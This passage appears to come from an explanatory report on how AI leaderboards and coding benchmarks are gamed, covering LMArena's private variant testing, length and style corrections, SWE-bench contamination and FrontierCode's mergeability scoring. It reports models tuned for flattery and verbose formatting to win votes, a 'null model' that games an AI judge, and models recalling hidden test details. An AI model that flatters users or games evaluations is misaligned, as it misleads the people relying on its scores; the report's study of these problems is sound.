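LMArena has since changed several rules. In mid-2025 its *Chatbot Arena Policy* stated that developers could test multiple variants, introduced a public list of retired models, and committed LMArena to publishing all the votes behind the leaderboard. The list addressed one of the study's complaints, that the Arena had almost stopped showing 205 models but had officially retired only 47. From September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site marked the ratings of models that developers had tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes came in. New votes reduce any inflation caused by lucky earlier votes. If 3,000 lucky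 votes stay in the calculation and 3,000 new ones are added, about half of the inflation remains.

The most relevant change for a case like Llama 4 is a rule in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), in force by April of that year. A developer that wants a leaderboard rating before a model's public release must confirm in writing that the tested and public versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Under this rule, Meta could not have kept its rating of 1417 on the leaderboard.

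The April rules also let developers choose a system prompt for the public models they entered. A system prompt is a standing instruction that can change how a model writes. By October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* no longer mentioned this option or gave new and leading models as examples of those that might appear more often.

The Arena has not adopted the study's two main recommendations: publishing every variant's rating permanently and limiting how many variants a developer can test at once, for example to three. Developers can still test as many private variants as the system can handle, see the results privately and withdraw any of them. The Arena refuses to stop a test in progress only if the model is already public. The rules now make it much harder to advertise a version that nobody can use, but a developer can still choose which version to release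 by which wins the most votes.

### Entering near-copies

A developer can benefit from luck without private tests by publicly entering several copies or near-copies of a model, such as versions saved at different points in the same training run. Hays and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology analyse this practice, which they call strategic candidacy.

The analysis is deliberately favourable to the Arena, because it assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes voters perfectly. Under that assumption, unlimited votes would produce the correct ranking and copies would be useless. With limited votes, each copy gives the developer another chance at a lucky score. If two identical entries each receive 3,000 votes, the luckier one will on average score about 3.6 points above its true strength, worth slightly more than one place. A copy also changes which opponents the other models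 face, which could help or hurt the developer. Hays and colleagues prove that this second effect is small when there are many votes per pair of models. Copying therefore helps when a model has a reasonable chance of coming first but is not certain to. In simulations based on Arena data, some models could rise substantially with one or a few copies.

The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models in advance. If the votes contradict that order, the models involved all receive the lowest rating among them. For example, if a developer enters model A and an identical copy, B, and ranks A higher, but the votes put B ahead, both receive A's rating.

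| Rating from votes | Rating under You-Rank-We-Rank | Developer's best rating |
|---|---|---|
| A 1507, B 1492 | A 1507, B 1492 | 1507 |
| A 1492, B 1507 | A 1492, B 1492 | 1492 |

In both cases the developer's best rating is the one A received from voters, so B adds nothing. Giving both models their average rating would be less effective. In the second case, both would receive 1499.5, so the copy would still help when A was unlucky and do no harm when A was lucky. Even with the remedy, a copy can slightly affect the other models' ratings. But Hays and colleagues prove that the most a developer can gain by entering copies shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of votes per pair, so quadrupling the votes halves this limit.

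The remedy should also make the ranking more accurate if developers know which of their models are better and say so honestly. In the simulations, it still improved accuracy when they made some mistakes. But it would not have prevented what Meta did, because it applies only to models already on the public leaderboard, and a developer can test several models privately and enter only the one that scores best. Preventing that would also require limits on private testing.

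The paper does not show that any developer has entered copies to gain rank, but it does give a reason to think that developers care about more than the overall ranking. In August 2025 OpenAI released open-weight models that were clearly weaker than its best ones and later entered them on the Arena, where they had no chance of coming first overall. Hays and colleagues therefore assume that developers compete for first place in several smaller rankings, such as those of open-weight or cheap models. When a buyer filters the leaderboard this way, the same rating is still the headline metric, but a quality that looks secondary in the main ranking, such as price, determines which models are included.

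### Paid evaluations and independence

The Arena originally depended on grants and donations. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives developers and other companies detailed analyses of model performance based on feedback from Arena users. The Arena's income and valuation then rose quickly.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Funding round | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
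| January 2026 | $30 million | $150 million | $1.7 billion |
| June 2026 | $100 million | – | – |
| October 2026 | more than $100 million | $200 million | $3.1 billion |

The January figures come from SiliconANGLE (2026) and *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised the company. The June figure comes from Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), which notes that customers pay for what they use and are not committed to recurring payments. The October figures are from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The company announced that round together with an Alignment Index, a new leaderboard for misbehaviour by AI agents.

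TechCrunch raised the obvious concern, a conflict of interest, in the title of its interview with the founders, *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. The founders respond by claiming "structural neutrality". Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive, described the site as "a free and independent platform" in *$100M in eight months*, while also saying that it works with AI laboratories to evaluate their models. According to TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026), the company presents itself to business customers as a neutral third party, separate from the laboratories it tests.

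None of these sources contains evidence that a customer has bought a better rank. The company has a strong reason not to sell one, since its evaluations would be worth little if buyers stopped trusting its ratings. Outsiders can check part of its work because it publishes the code that calculates the ratings and some of its data, but they can't see the private variants or what developers learned from testing them.

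A more likely effect of the business is that developers get better at winning votes. A company that buys AI Evaluations learns in detail what Arena users like and dislike, and the same users' votes determine its public rank. This can improve its products where Arena users and its customers want the same things. It also makes the rank easier to optimize for, and gives an advantage to the developers with the most money to spend on evaluation, even if they don't test private variants.

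## Removing length and style from preference scores

People comparing two AI answers tend to prefer the longer one, and the one with more headings, lists and bold text. So do AI judges, the language models that some leaderboards use in place of voters. A developer can therefore win votes by changing how its model writes, even if the answers are no more accurate. Two leaderboards have corrected their headline metrics for this, AlpacaEval in 2024 and the Arena in 2025. The Arena's corrected score began as an optional view, and is one of the few secondary metrics that later determined a leaderboard's ranking.

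### How much style affects judgments

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare answers with deliberate flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. *Style Outweighs Substance* reports that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment, although researchers rely on such judges to show that many new training methods work.

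*Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found more than 1,000 Arena prompts that consisted only of a greeting, such as "hi there". The replies often hardly differed, but voters still picked a winner 79 percent of the time, compared with about 73 percent across all prompts. Some choices between the greeting replies were probably arbitrary, but any real preference must have been mostly about style.

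Liu (2026) analysed 140,000 Arena votes and found that word count was the strongest stylistic predictor of a win, but that style explained only about 4 percent of the variance. This effect is larger than it sounds, because single votes are very noisy. When two models are evenly matched, the result of a vote (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) has a variance of 0.25. Four percent of that is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical shift of 10 percentage points in the chance of winning. That is more than the 8-point edge that the Arena's first-ranked model had over the 20th in March 2026. Much of the stylistic variation averages out over many votes, but a model with a consistently popular style could still climb many places.

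### AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval is a set of 805 instructions typical of what people ask a chatbot. The tested model and a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo, respond to each one. GPT-4 Turbo also judges each pair of responses, giving the probability that the tested model's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities.

Stanford researchers built AlpacaEval to guide the development of their own small model, Alpaca. They didn't correct for the AI judge's bias toward longer answers because people showed a similar bias. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, they found that models could exploit the judge's biases in ways that probably would not have worked on people. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

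They did this with a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's preference on each instruction:

P(model preferred) = logistic(θ + φ × tanh(d/s) + ψγ)

Here logistic(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability, and θ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline. The difference in length between the two answers is d, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is the effect of length on the judge. Because the tanh function flattens out, an enormously long answer affects the judge only slightly more than a very long one. The last term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline (γ) and how much that difficulty helps each model (ψ).

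After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and averaged the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. If θ is 0.06, φ is 0.7, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the judge prefers the model with a probability of logistic(0.06 + 0.7 × 0.76), or 64 percent, leaving out the last term. Without the length term, the probability falls to logistic(0.06), or 51.5 percent.

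Dubois and colleagues asked models to be as concise or as detailed as possible to see how easily a developer could manipulate the score. Each cell gives the win rates with the ordinary, concise and detailed prompts.

| Model | Original win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 / 22.9 / 64.3 | 50.0 / 41.9 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 / 13.7 / 24.6 | 23.7 / 23.0 / 23.2 |
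| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 / 9.4 / 23.2 | 30.2 / 21.6 / 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 / 9.2 / 24.4 | 25.3 / 18.2 / 30.3 |

On the original metric, asking Claude 2.1 for more detail would have put it above the leaderboard's main GPT-4 entry, which scored 23.6 percent. With length control, the same request still raised Claude's score, but Claude stayed well below GPT-4's 38.1 percent. The remaining gains may reflect bias that the regression missed, or the detailed answers may really have been better.

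The correction also changed the ranking considerably:

| Model | Average length (characters) | Original win rate | Length-controlled | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 1,140 | 15.8 | 30.2 | up 20 |
| Mistral Large | 1,362 | 21.4 | 32.7 | up 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 1,388 | 29.0 | 40.4 | up 5 |
| Snorkel-Mistral-PairRM | 2,616 | 34.9 | 30.0 | down 8 |
| Contextual-KTO-Mistral-PairRM | 2,521 | 33.2 | 29.7 | down 8 |

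Open models ranked second, third and fourth before the correction, and each fell eight places after it. Their names all include PairRM, a small model that picks the better of two answers, so their developers had evidently used automatic preferences in training or to select answers. Dubois and colleagues say the changes are consistent with open models having exploited the length bias. But training on preferences can lengthen answers even if the developer isn't trying to score well on AlpacaEval, because the people or models supplying those preferences often favour longer answers too.

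Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This improvement is encouraging but not conclusive (p = 0.07).

Dubois and colleagues also tried to exploit the correction. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to shortness, and the correction raised the win rate from 3.7 percent to 25.9. Restricting the size of φ reduced it to 12.2, still too high but well below what GPT-4 scored with its full answers. The judge also had weaknesses other than length. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent for a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant output to every instruction.

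### The Arena's style control

*Does style matter?* (2024), from LMSYS, the research group that then ran the Arena, introduced a similar correction for human votes. LMSYS wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than users' experience suggested. To the statistical model that turns votes into ratings, it added terms for answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. As in AlpacaEval, a model's corrected rating leaves these terms out. But the Arena estimates one length effect for all models, not a separate one for each as AlpacaEval does.

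For each feature, the program divides the difference between the two answers' values by their total, then rescales the result. A 20-token gap therefore counts for much less between answers of 500 and 520 tokens than between answers of 20 and 40. The next table gives the estimated coefficients. Its last column shows them in rating points, calculated by multiplying by 400/ln 10, or about 174.

| Feature | Length or formatting alone | All four features together | Rating points per unit |
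|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.267 | 0.249 | 43 |
| Lists | 0.111 | 0.031 | 5 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.056 | 0.019 | 3 |

If two models are otherwise equal, the one whose answer is one unit longer should win about 56 percent of the votes. Most of the apparent appeal of lists disappears once the regression includes length, presumably because answers with lists tend to be long.

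These were the effects on some models' overall ranks:

| Model | Uncorrected | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change, and on hard prompts it rose only from fourth to third. Claude 3 Opus gained more from correcting for formatting than from correcting for length, even though the formatting coefficients are small. The new ranking matched what LMSYS had suspected about Claude and GPT-4o-mini, which makes the ranking more plausible. But those suspicions prompted the analysis, so the match isn't independent confirmation.

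Style control was optional at first, and it is unclear when it became the default. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) still compared the style-controlled ranking with an uncorrected "overall" one after Llama 4's release in April. When LMArena relaunched its site in May, it described style control as a feature without calling it the default. On August 26, 2025, Arena announced that its search leaderboard would default to the ordinary rating model, which implies that style control was by then the default elsewhere. The company says it has logged all changes to its methods since July 2025, and the log doesn't include the switch, so the switch probably happened between April and early July.

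Arena has also used the method to study other biases. In Chen and colleagues' analysis, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. Correcting for tone and emojis as well as formatting lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and the experimental Llama 4 and raised Claude 3.7's rank. In May 2026 Arena began correcting votes from ordinary chats for two more biases, one towards the answer on the left and one towards models from the same company as earlier answers in the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival voting leaderboard that corrects for length, formatting and loading time.

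### Evidence that developers responded

If the 2024 coefficient measures a real effect, a developer that made its answers one unit longer than its rivals' could expect to gain about 43 points on the uncorrected ranking and nothing on the corrected one. We would therefore expect answers to stop getting longer, or at least to grow more slowly, after the switch.

No published study seems to have tested this. The right test would give each developer's successive models the same prompts and count the words, headings and lists in their answers before and after the change. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* reports that the style coefficients were fairly stable from April to July 2025, but these measure what voters reward, not how models write. The accompanying dataset includes the length and formatting of each answer, but it ends in July 2025, too soon for most developers to have trained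 new models in response. Chen and colleagues remark that recent models seemed more emotionally expressive than older ones, but they did not measure the trend.

Even a good study might find that the switch to style control had only a small effect. Style control removes the reward for length without rewarding brevity, so a developer with long-winded models has no reason to shorten their answers unless customers complain or the extra text costs too much to generate. A public backlash against flattering chatbots in spring 2025 could also have changed how models write at about the same time as the switch.

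The evidence about which score developers advertise is nearly as thin. Meta quoted a rating of 1417 for Llama 4, which was almost certainly uncorrected because it matched the model's second place on the default ranking at the time. This is one case, and nobody seems to have systematically compared launch announcements from before and after the corrected rating became the default. After that change, a developer could quote the corrected rating without deliberately choosing it.

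Researchers who develop training methods quickly adopted AlpacaEval's correction. Within about two months of Dubois and colleagues' paper, *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) described both the original and the length-controlled win rates in its evaluation methods. *RainbowPO* (2024), another paper on training from preferences, explained the corrected rate and the reason for it. Two papers don't establish how common this was. In machine translation, by contrast, most of the proposed replacements for BLEU never appeared in other researchers' papers. AlpacaEval's creators made the correction themselves, and their software calculates both numbers, so researchers could report the new score and still compare their results with earlier work.

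Surge AI also alleges that developers deliberately tuned style to win votes. It claims that when a laboratory's leaders demand a higher Arena score within a month, researchers adjust formatting, length and flattery instead of making the model smarter. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's pursuit of a high Arena rank was a major cause of its models' excessive flattery in 2025. Surge AI sells training data and evaluations by human experts, so it has a commercial interest in discrediting popular votes. If the Journal's report is right, it is good evidence that Arena rankings influenced training, but correcting for length and formatting would not have removed the incentive to flatter.

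### Whether style is part of quality

The main objection to these corrections is that style is part of what users value. A clear list can be easier to follow than a dense paragraph, and a longer answer may include a necessary warning. LMSYS accepts that both style and substance affect human preferences and that the regression can't fully separate them. For example, a mathematics answer that shows each step is longer and often better. If voters prefer it for the explanation, the regression may attribute part of that preference to length and wrongly lower the model's rating. LMSYS proposed addressing this with randomized trials, which could show voters the same content at different lengths or in different formats.

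There is a good argument for correcting AlpacaEval for length. Dubois and colleagues compared its ranking with one from Arena votes that were not corrected for length. If AlpacaEval's AI judge had valued length only as much as people do, the correction should have made its ranking less like the Arena's. Instead the two became more alike, which suggests that the judge overvalued length. This argument can't justify the Arena's own correction, because the Arena's votes are themselves the human preferences.

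The case for style control on the Arena depends more on the difference between judging an answer and using it. The software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that voters give style too much weight when they compare single responses, and that people choose differently when they have work to do. Wu and Aji's results support the first claim, since even their expert judges could be too lenient about factual errors. Users can also ask for a shorter answer or bullet points, but asking a model to know more facts doesn't help. A style-controlled ranking is therefore more useful to people willing to write such instructions than to people who use the model's default answers.

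How much to correct also depends on the task. Arena returned its search leaderboard to uncorrected votes because it had noticed that style affected search votes differently from ordinary chat votes and wanted to study the difference first.

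## Tests passed as the score for coding models

SWE-bench Verified, the best-known benchmark that grades code by running it, ranks models by pass rate. This is the share of tasks on which a model's code passes a set of automatic tests. Pass rate avoids the biases of voters and AI judges, but it doesn't measure other qualities that programmers care about, so a tangled fix that passes the tests scores the same as a clear one.

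### How SWE-bench Verified works

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from a resolved issue (a bug report or request). The model receives the issue and the project's code from just before the human fix, and edits the code. The benchmark then runs hidden tests on the edited code. Some of these tests failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they check whether the model has solved the problem. Others passed both before and after, so they check that it hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

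OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from SymPy, an algebra library. A user reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the text `(2*x)/(x-1)` because it used a variable before giving it a value. The hidden test runs the function on the same text and checks that it returns the right expression. Either a careful repair or a clumsy workaround would pass, as long as the older tests still passed.

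Many of the original tasks were unfair. One required a warning message with exact wording that the issue never mentioned. OpenAI had 93 developers review 1,699 tasks, three to a task, and discarded the 68.3 percent in which at least one reviewer found a serious flaw. OpenAI published 500 of the rest in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2 percent of them, compared with 16 percent of the original set. The reviewers estimated that only 45 of the 500 would take an experienced engineer more than an hour.

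### From 33 to 97 percent

Developers soon began citing the score in their announcements. In October 2024 Anthropic reported that an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 49 percent, beating the previous best of 45. The first chart in Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, from February 2025, shows SWE-bench Verified results. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, writes that release posts over the following year used the score as the standard measure of coding progress, and that companies used it to choose which tools to buy.

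The table gives developers' own figures, some of them from the compilations Papernotes' *Claude 3.5/3.7 Sonnet* and There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*.

| Date | Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | 33.2% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (updated) | 49.0% |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63.7% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 74.9% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% |
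| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% |

By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97 percent on the benchmark in tests by Vals AI, a company that evaluates models independently. Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

Developers rarely say what they trained for, but Anthropic also wrote in the Claude 3.7 announcement that it had "optimized somewhat less" for mathematics and programming competitions and had moved towards the work that businesses use models for. Anthropic may have been following its customers, since coding tools were becoming a large business, or it may have changed which benchmarks it wanted to win. Repairing real software serves both aims, so the rise in scores can't show which mattered more.

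### Choices behind the published number

To edit a project during a test, a model needs a harness, which is the set of prompts, tools and software it runs in. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench had ranged from 2.7 to 28.3 percent, depending on the harness. Anthropic said that its own score of 49 percent measured the model and harness together. It had designed the harness for its new model, and predicted that other developers would "quickly find new, better ways to improve SWE-bench scores".

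Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* is useful for comparison because nearly every model ran in the same simple harness, which gives the model only a command line. The next table shows its results beside the six highest developer-reported scores listed by There's An AI For That.

| Model | Developer's figure | Vals AI's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.6% | 82.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | 76.4% |
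| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.6% | 78.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 80.4% | 68.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 80.2% | 74.2% |

The scores that developers report for the last five models differ by at most 0.7 points, much less than the standard error of about 1.8 points on a score of 80 percent. In the common harness, their scores span 10 points, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first of the five. The developers' figures are 5 points higher on average. They may still be accurate, since a model may work better with tools designed for it. But a company's own harness doesn't always raise its model's score. GPT-5.5 scored 76.4 percent in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and 82.6 percent in Vals AI's harness.

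A developer can also let the model try each task several times and submit the attempt that a ranking program scores highest. This raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 63.7 to 70.3 percent. *Claude Sonnet 5*, a page by Verdent, which sells a coding agent, gives Anthropic's figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 as 77.2 percent with one attempt and 82.0 percent with several in parallel. Verdent also reports that its own agent's score rose from 76.1 to 81.2 percent under a more generous rule, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts passes. A user can't benefit from this rule in the same way, because a new bug has no hidden tests to identify the right attempt.

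Some developers left out tasks that didn't run properly on their computers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 63.7 percent is based on 489 tasks, and counting the other 11 as failures would lower it to 62.3. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and counting the other 23 as failures would lower its score from 74.9 percent to about 71. The real effect was probably tiny. Epoch AI excludes 16 tasks for similar reasons and found that doing so would change GPT-5 Mini's score by only 0.1 points.

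These problems continued on newer benchmarks. In the first week of September 2026, four companies released models and published scores on DeepSWE, another software test. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the announcements:

| Model | Developer | DeepSWE score at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 75.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 74.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 73.7% |
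| Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 67.4% |

Each developer tested its own model under its own conditions, which it disclosed only in part, so these figures alone don't establish that Meta's model is the best at coding or that Anthropic's is far behind. Google and Meta took their rivals' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard, and OpenAI's comparison table repeats whole sequences of numbers from Anthropic's. Marie had found the same copying in his survey of machine translation papers. He objects to tables that combine a newly tuned result for one model with old or second-hand results for the others, not to copying itself.

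The discrepancies can be large. On AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, Anthropic gave its own Claude Opus 5 a score of 26.9 percent, while Meta gave it 50.3. A higher score for a rival doesn't make Meta look better, so this looks more like a difference in versions or settings than a trick. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Meta's score for the same model was 7 points lower than Anthropic's.

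### OpenAI withdraws its own benchmark

On February 23, 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that it had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these tasks:

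- In 35.5 percent, the tests demanded details that the issue didn't specify. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct solution with a different name fails.
- In 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra features. One human fix had resolved three issues at once, and the tests covered all three, but the model received the description of only one.
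- The other 5.1 percent had various problems.

OpenAI chose tasks that were difficult for o3, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16 percent, which is still well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent.

OpenAI also looked for contamination. It had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns to draw out details they could only have learned in training. GPT-5.2 reproduced the essential lines of one human fix from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recalled a fix from little more than the task's ID. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, it mentioned a parameter in its reasoning that the hidden tests required and that was introduced in a later version of the software.

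The tasks come from popular public projects, so a model can learn the answers without anyone intending it. These findings therefore show exposure, but they don't show that anyone deliberately trained on the test or how many points exposure added to each model's score.

The Decoder suggested that OpenAI might have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. The three highest reported scores that month belonged to Anthropic and Google, which is consistent with that motive. But OpenAI included its own model among the contaminated ones and published examples of the prompts and answers, so the case for contamination doesn't depend on trusting OpenAI's motives.

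Scores kept rising after the withdrawal, although OpenAI no longer used the benchmark to advertise its models. GPT-5.2 had scored 75.8 percent in Vals AI's common harness. GPT-5.5 later scored 82.6 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2 percent. The 20-point gain may reflect better coding ability, more exposure to the answers, or both.

The highest scores suggest some exposure. Claude Opus 5 scored 97 percent, failing only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the roughly 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered seriously flawed. Either the reviewers exaggerated the flaws or the model met requirements that the issues left out, by guessing or by drawing on its training. Knowledge of later versions of a library would help with that, and it's also useful in ordinary programming.

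OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of tasks from Scale AI, as the replacement. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* says developers moved to it as scores on the older test neared the maximum. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks then rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI audited this benchmark too in July 2026, and its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. Some of the flaws raise models' scores, because incomplete tests let incomplete fixes pass.

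Developers had reported these scores while doubting them. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-5.5 added a note about memorization to its SWE-Bench Pro score, and that Anthropic added a similar footnote for Claude Opus 4.7. This suggests that developers feel obliged to publish a score that buyers and journalists expect, even if they no longer trust it.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

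A programmer who wants to change an open-source project submits a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the code. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, used this decision to check SWE-bench Verified. It had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects review 296 changes that GPT-5 and four Claude models wrote for 95 tasks. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a human or a model had written each change.

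The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68 percent. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model whose changes they accepted 34 percent of the time would score 50 percent. After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower than on the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else or didn't fix the problem.

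The comparison isn't entirely fair to the models, because each had one attempt, while a human programmer usually gets comments and revises the change. METR was lenient in other ways, removing leftover debugging files and asking maintainers to ignore missing tests. An earlier METR study also compared test results with code review, but it covered only 18 tasks and METR's own staff did the reviewing.

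If developers trained only for passing tests, the gap between the two scores should widen as models improve. METR found that the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, with a standard error of 5.5. When it included only models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, so this is very weak evidence that developers neglected what the tests don't measure.

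Code quality also appears to have improved without a leaderboard to reward it. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks and its successor, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on 63. METR found that the newer model's main advance was in code quality. GPT-5 passed 61 but had substantially more trouble with quality than the Anthropic models. Anthropic may have worked harder on something its customers noticed, although METR's data can't show why the models differ.

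### FrontierCode's all-or-nothing rule

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, tried to turn the maintainer's decision into a benchmark. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe the first version, released in June. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the grading criteria, and spent more than 40 hours on each task. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would refuse to merge a change that failed them. The rest cover lesser matters such as readability. A solution's score is

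0 if it fails any blocker, and otherwise (weight of the criteria it meets) / (weight of all criteria).

Ordinary tests check that the model's change works. A program also runs the tests the model wrote on the original, broken code. They should fail there, because a test that passes on the broken code wouldn't have caught the bug. Other checks limit how many files or lines the model may alter, and a language model judges style and design.

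One task asks for a new function that prints every warning in a C++ program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for only the first line of a longer warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, but if somebody later changed where the function sends its warnings, the message would be split between two places. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

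Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the benchmark in October, with larger changes and 43 percent more blockers. The new version also tests thoroughness, for example by checking that a model fixes a bug everywhere it occurs, not just where the user noticed it. On the same day, Artificial Analysis gave FrontierCode 2.0 a 15 percent weight in its Intelligence Index, which became the first major ranking to count mergeability.

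The new rule seems to change the order of models considerably. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro led with 67 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where a task counts only if its tests pass. On FrontierCode 2.0 it wasn't among the top four and apparently scored no more than 28 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 led with 46. Similarly, the older Kimi K3 was less than 4 points behind the leader on SWE-bench Verified in Vals AI's results, but 28 points behind on FrontierCode 2.0 in Cognition's.

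The scoring rule can't explain all of this, because the tasks differ too. Terminal-Bench's instructions are long and precise, while FrontierCode's are short and leave the model to infer what the maintainer wants. Scores on SWE-bench Verified are also clustered near 100 percent. METR graded the same changes in two ways, so its study is a better test of the rule, but it covers only five models, all from 2025 or earlier.

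There is no good evidence yet that these rankings have led developers to train for mergeable code. The index has included FrontierCode only since late October 2026, too recently to have influenced much training. The best score on earlier versions of the benchmark rose from 34.3 percent on the main set in June to 54.6 percent in October, but the benchmark changed slightly in between and coding models were improving generally.

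The scores of Cognition's own model, SWE-2, are a hint that developers may have fitted their models to the first tasks. SWE-2 came third of eight on FrontierCode 1.1 with 50.0 percent, then sixth on version 2.0 with 23.9 percent. Grok 4.7 scored slightly lower than SWE-2 on the old version, but its score fell only to 28.6 percent. Tuning a model to the old tasks would produce this pattern. However, the scores of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell by about as much as SWE-2's, so the new tasks may be harder for some kinds of models. SWE-2's drop in rank does suggest that Cognition didn't design the new version to favour itself.

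A fair test would follow successive models from several developers on unchanged tasks, and compare how often they pass the functional tests with how often they clear the other blockers. If the ranking influences developers, the rate for the other blockers should start to rise faster some months after October 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition reports a separate pass rate, but that rate combines all blockers, so it can't be used for this comparison.

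### The case for pass rates

One great advantage of tests over maintainers is that the same code gets the same result every time. METR's maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted. FrontierCode reduces this variation with written criteria, but a maintainer still had to decide which preferences should block a change. It also uses a language model as its judge, and such judges have the biases seen on AlpacaEval.

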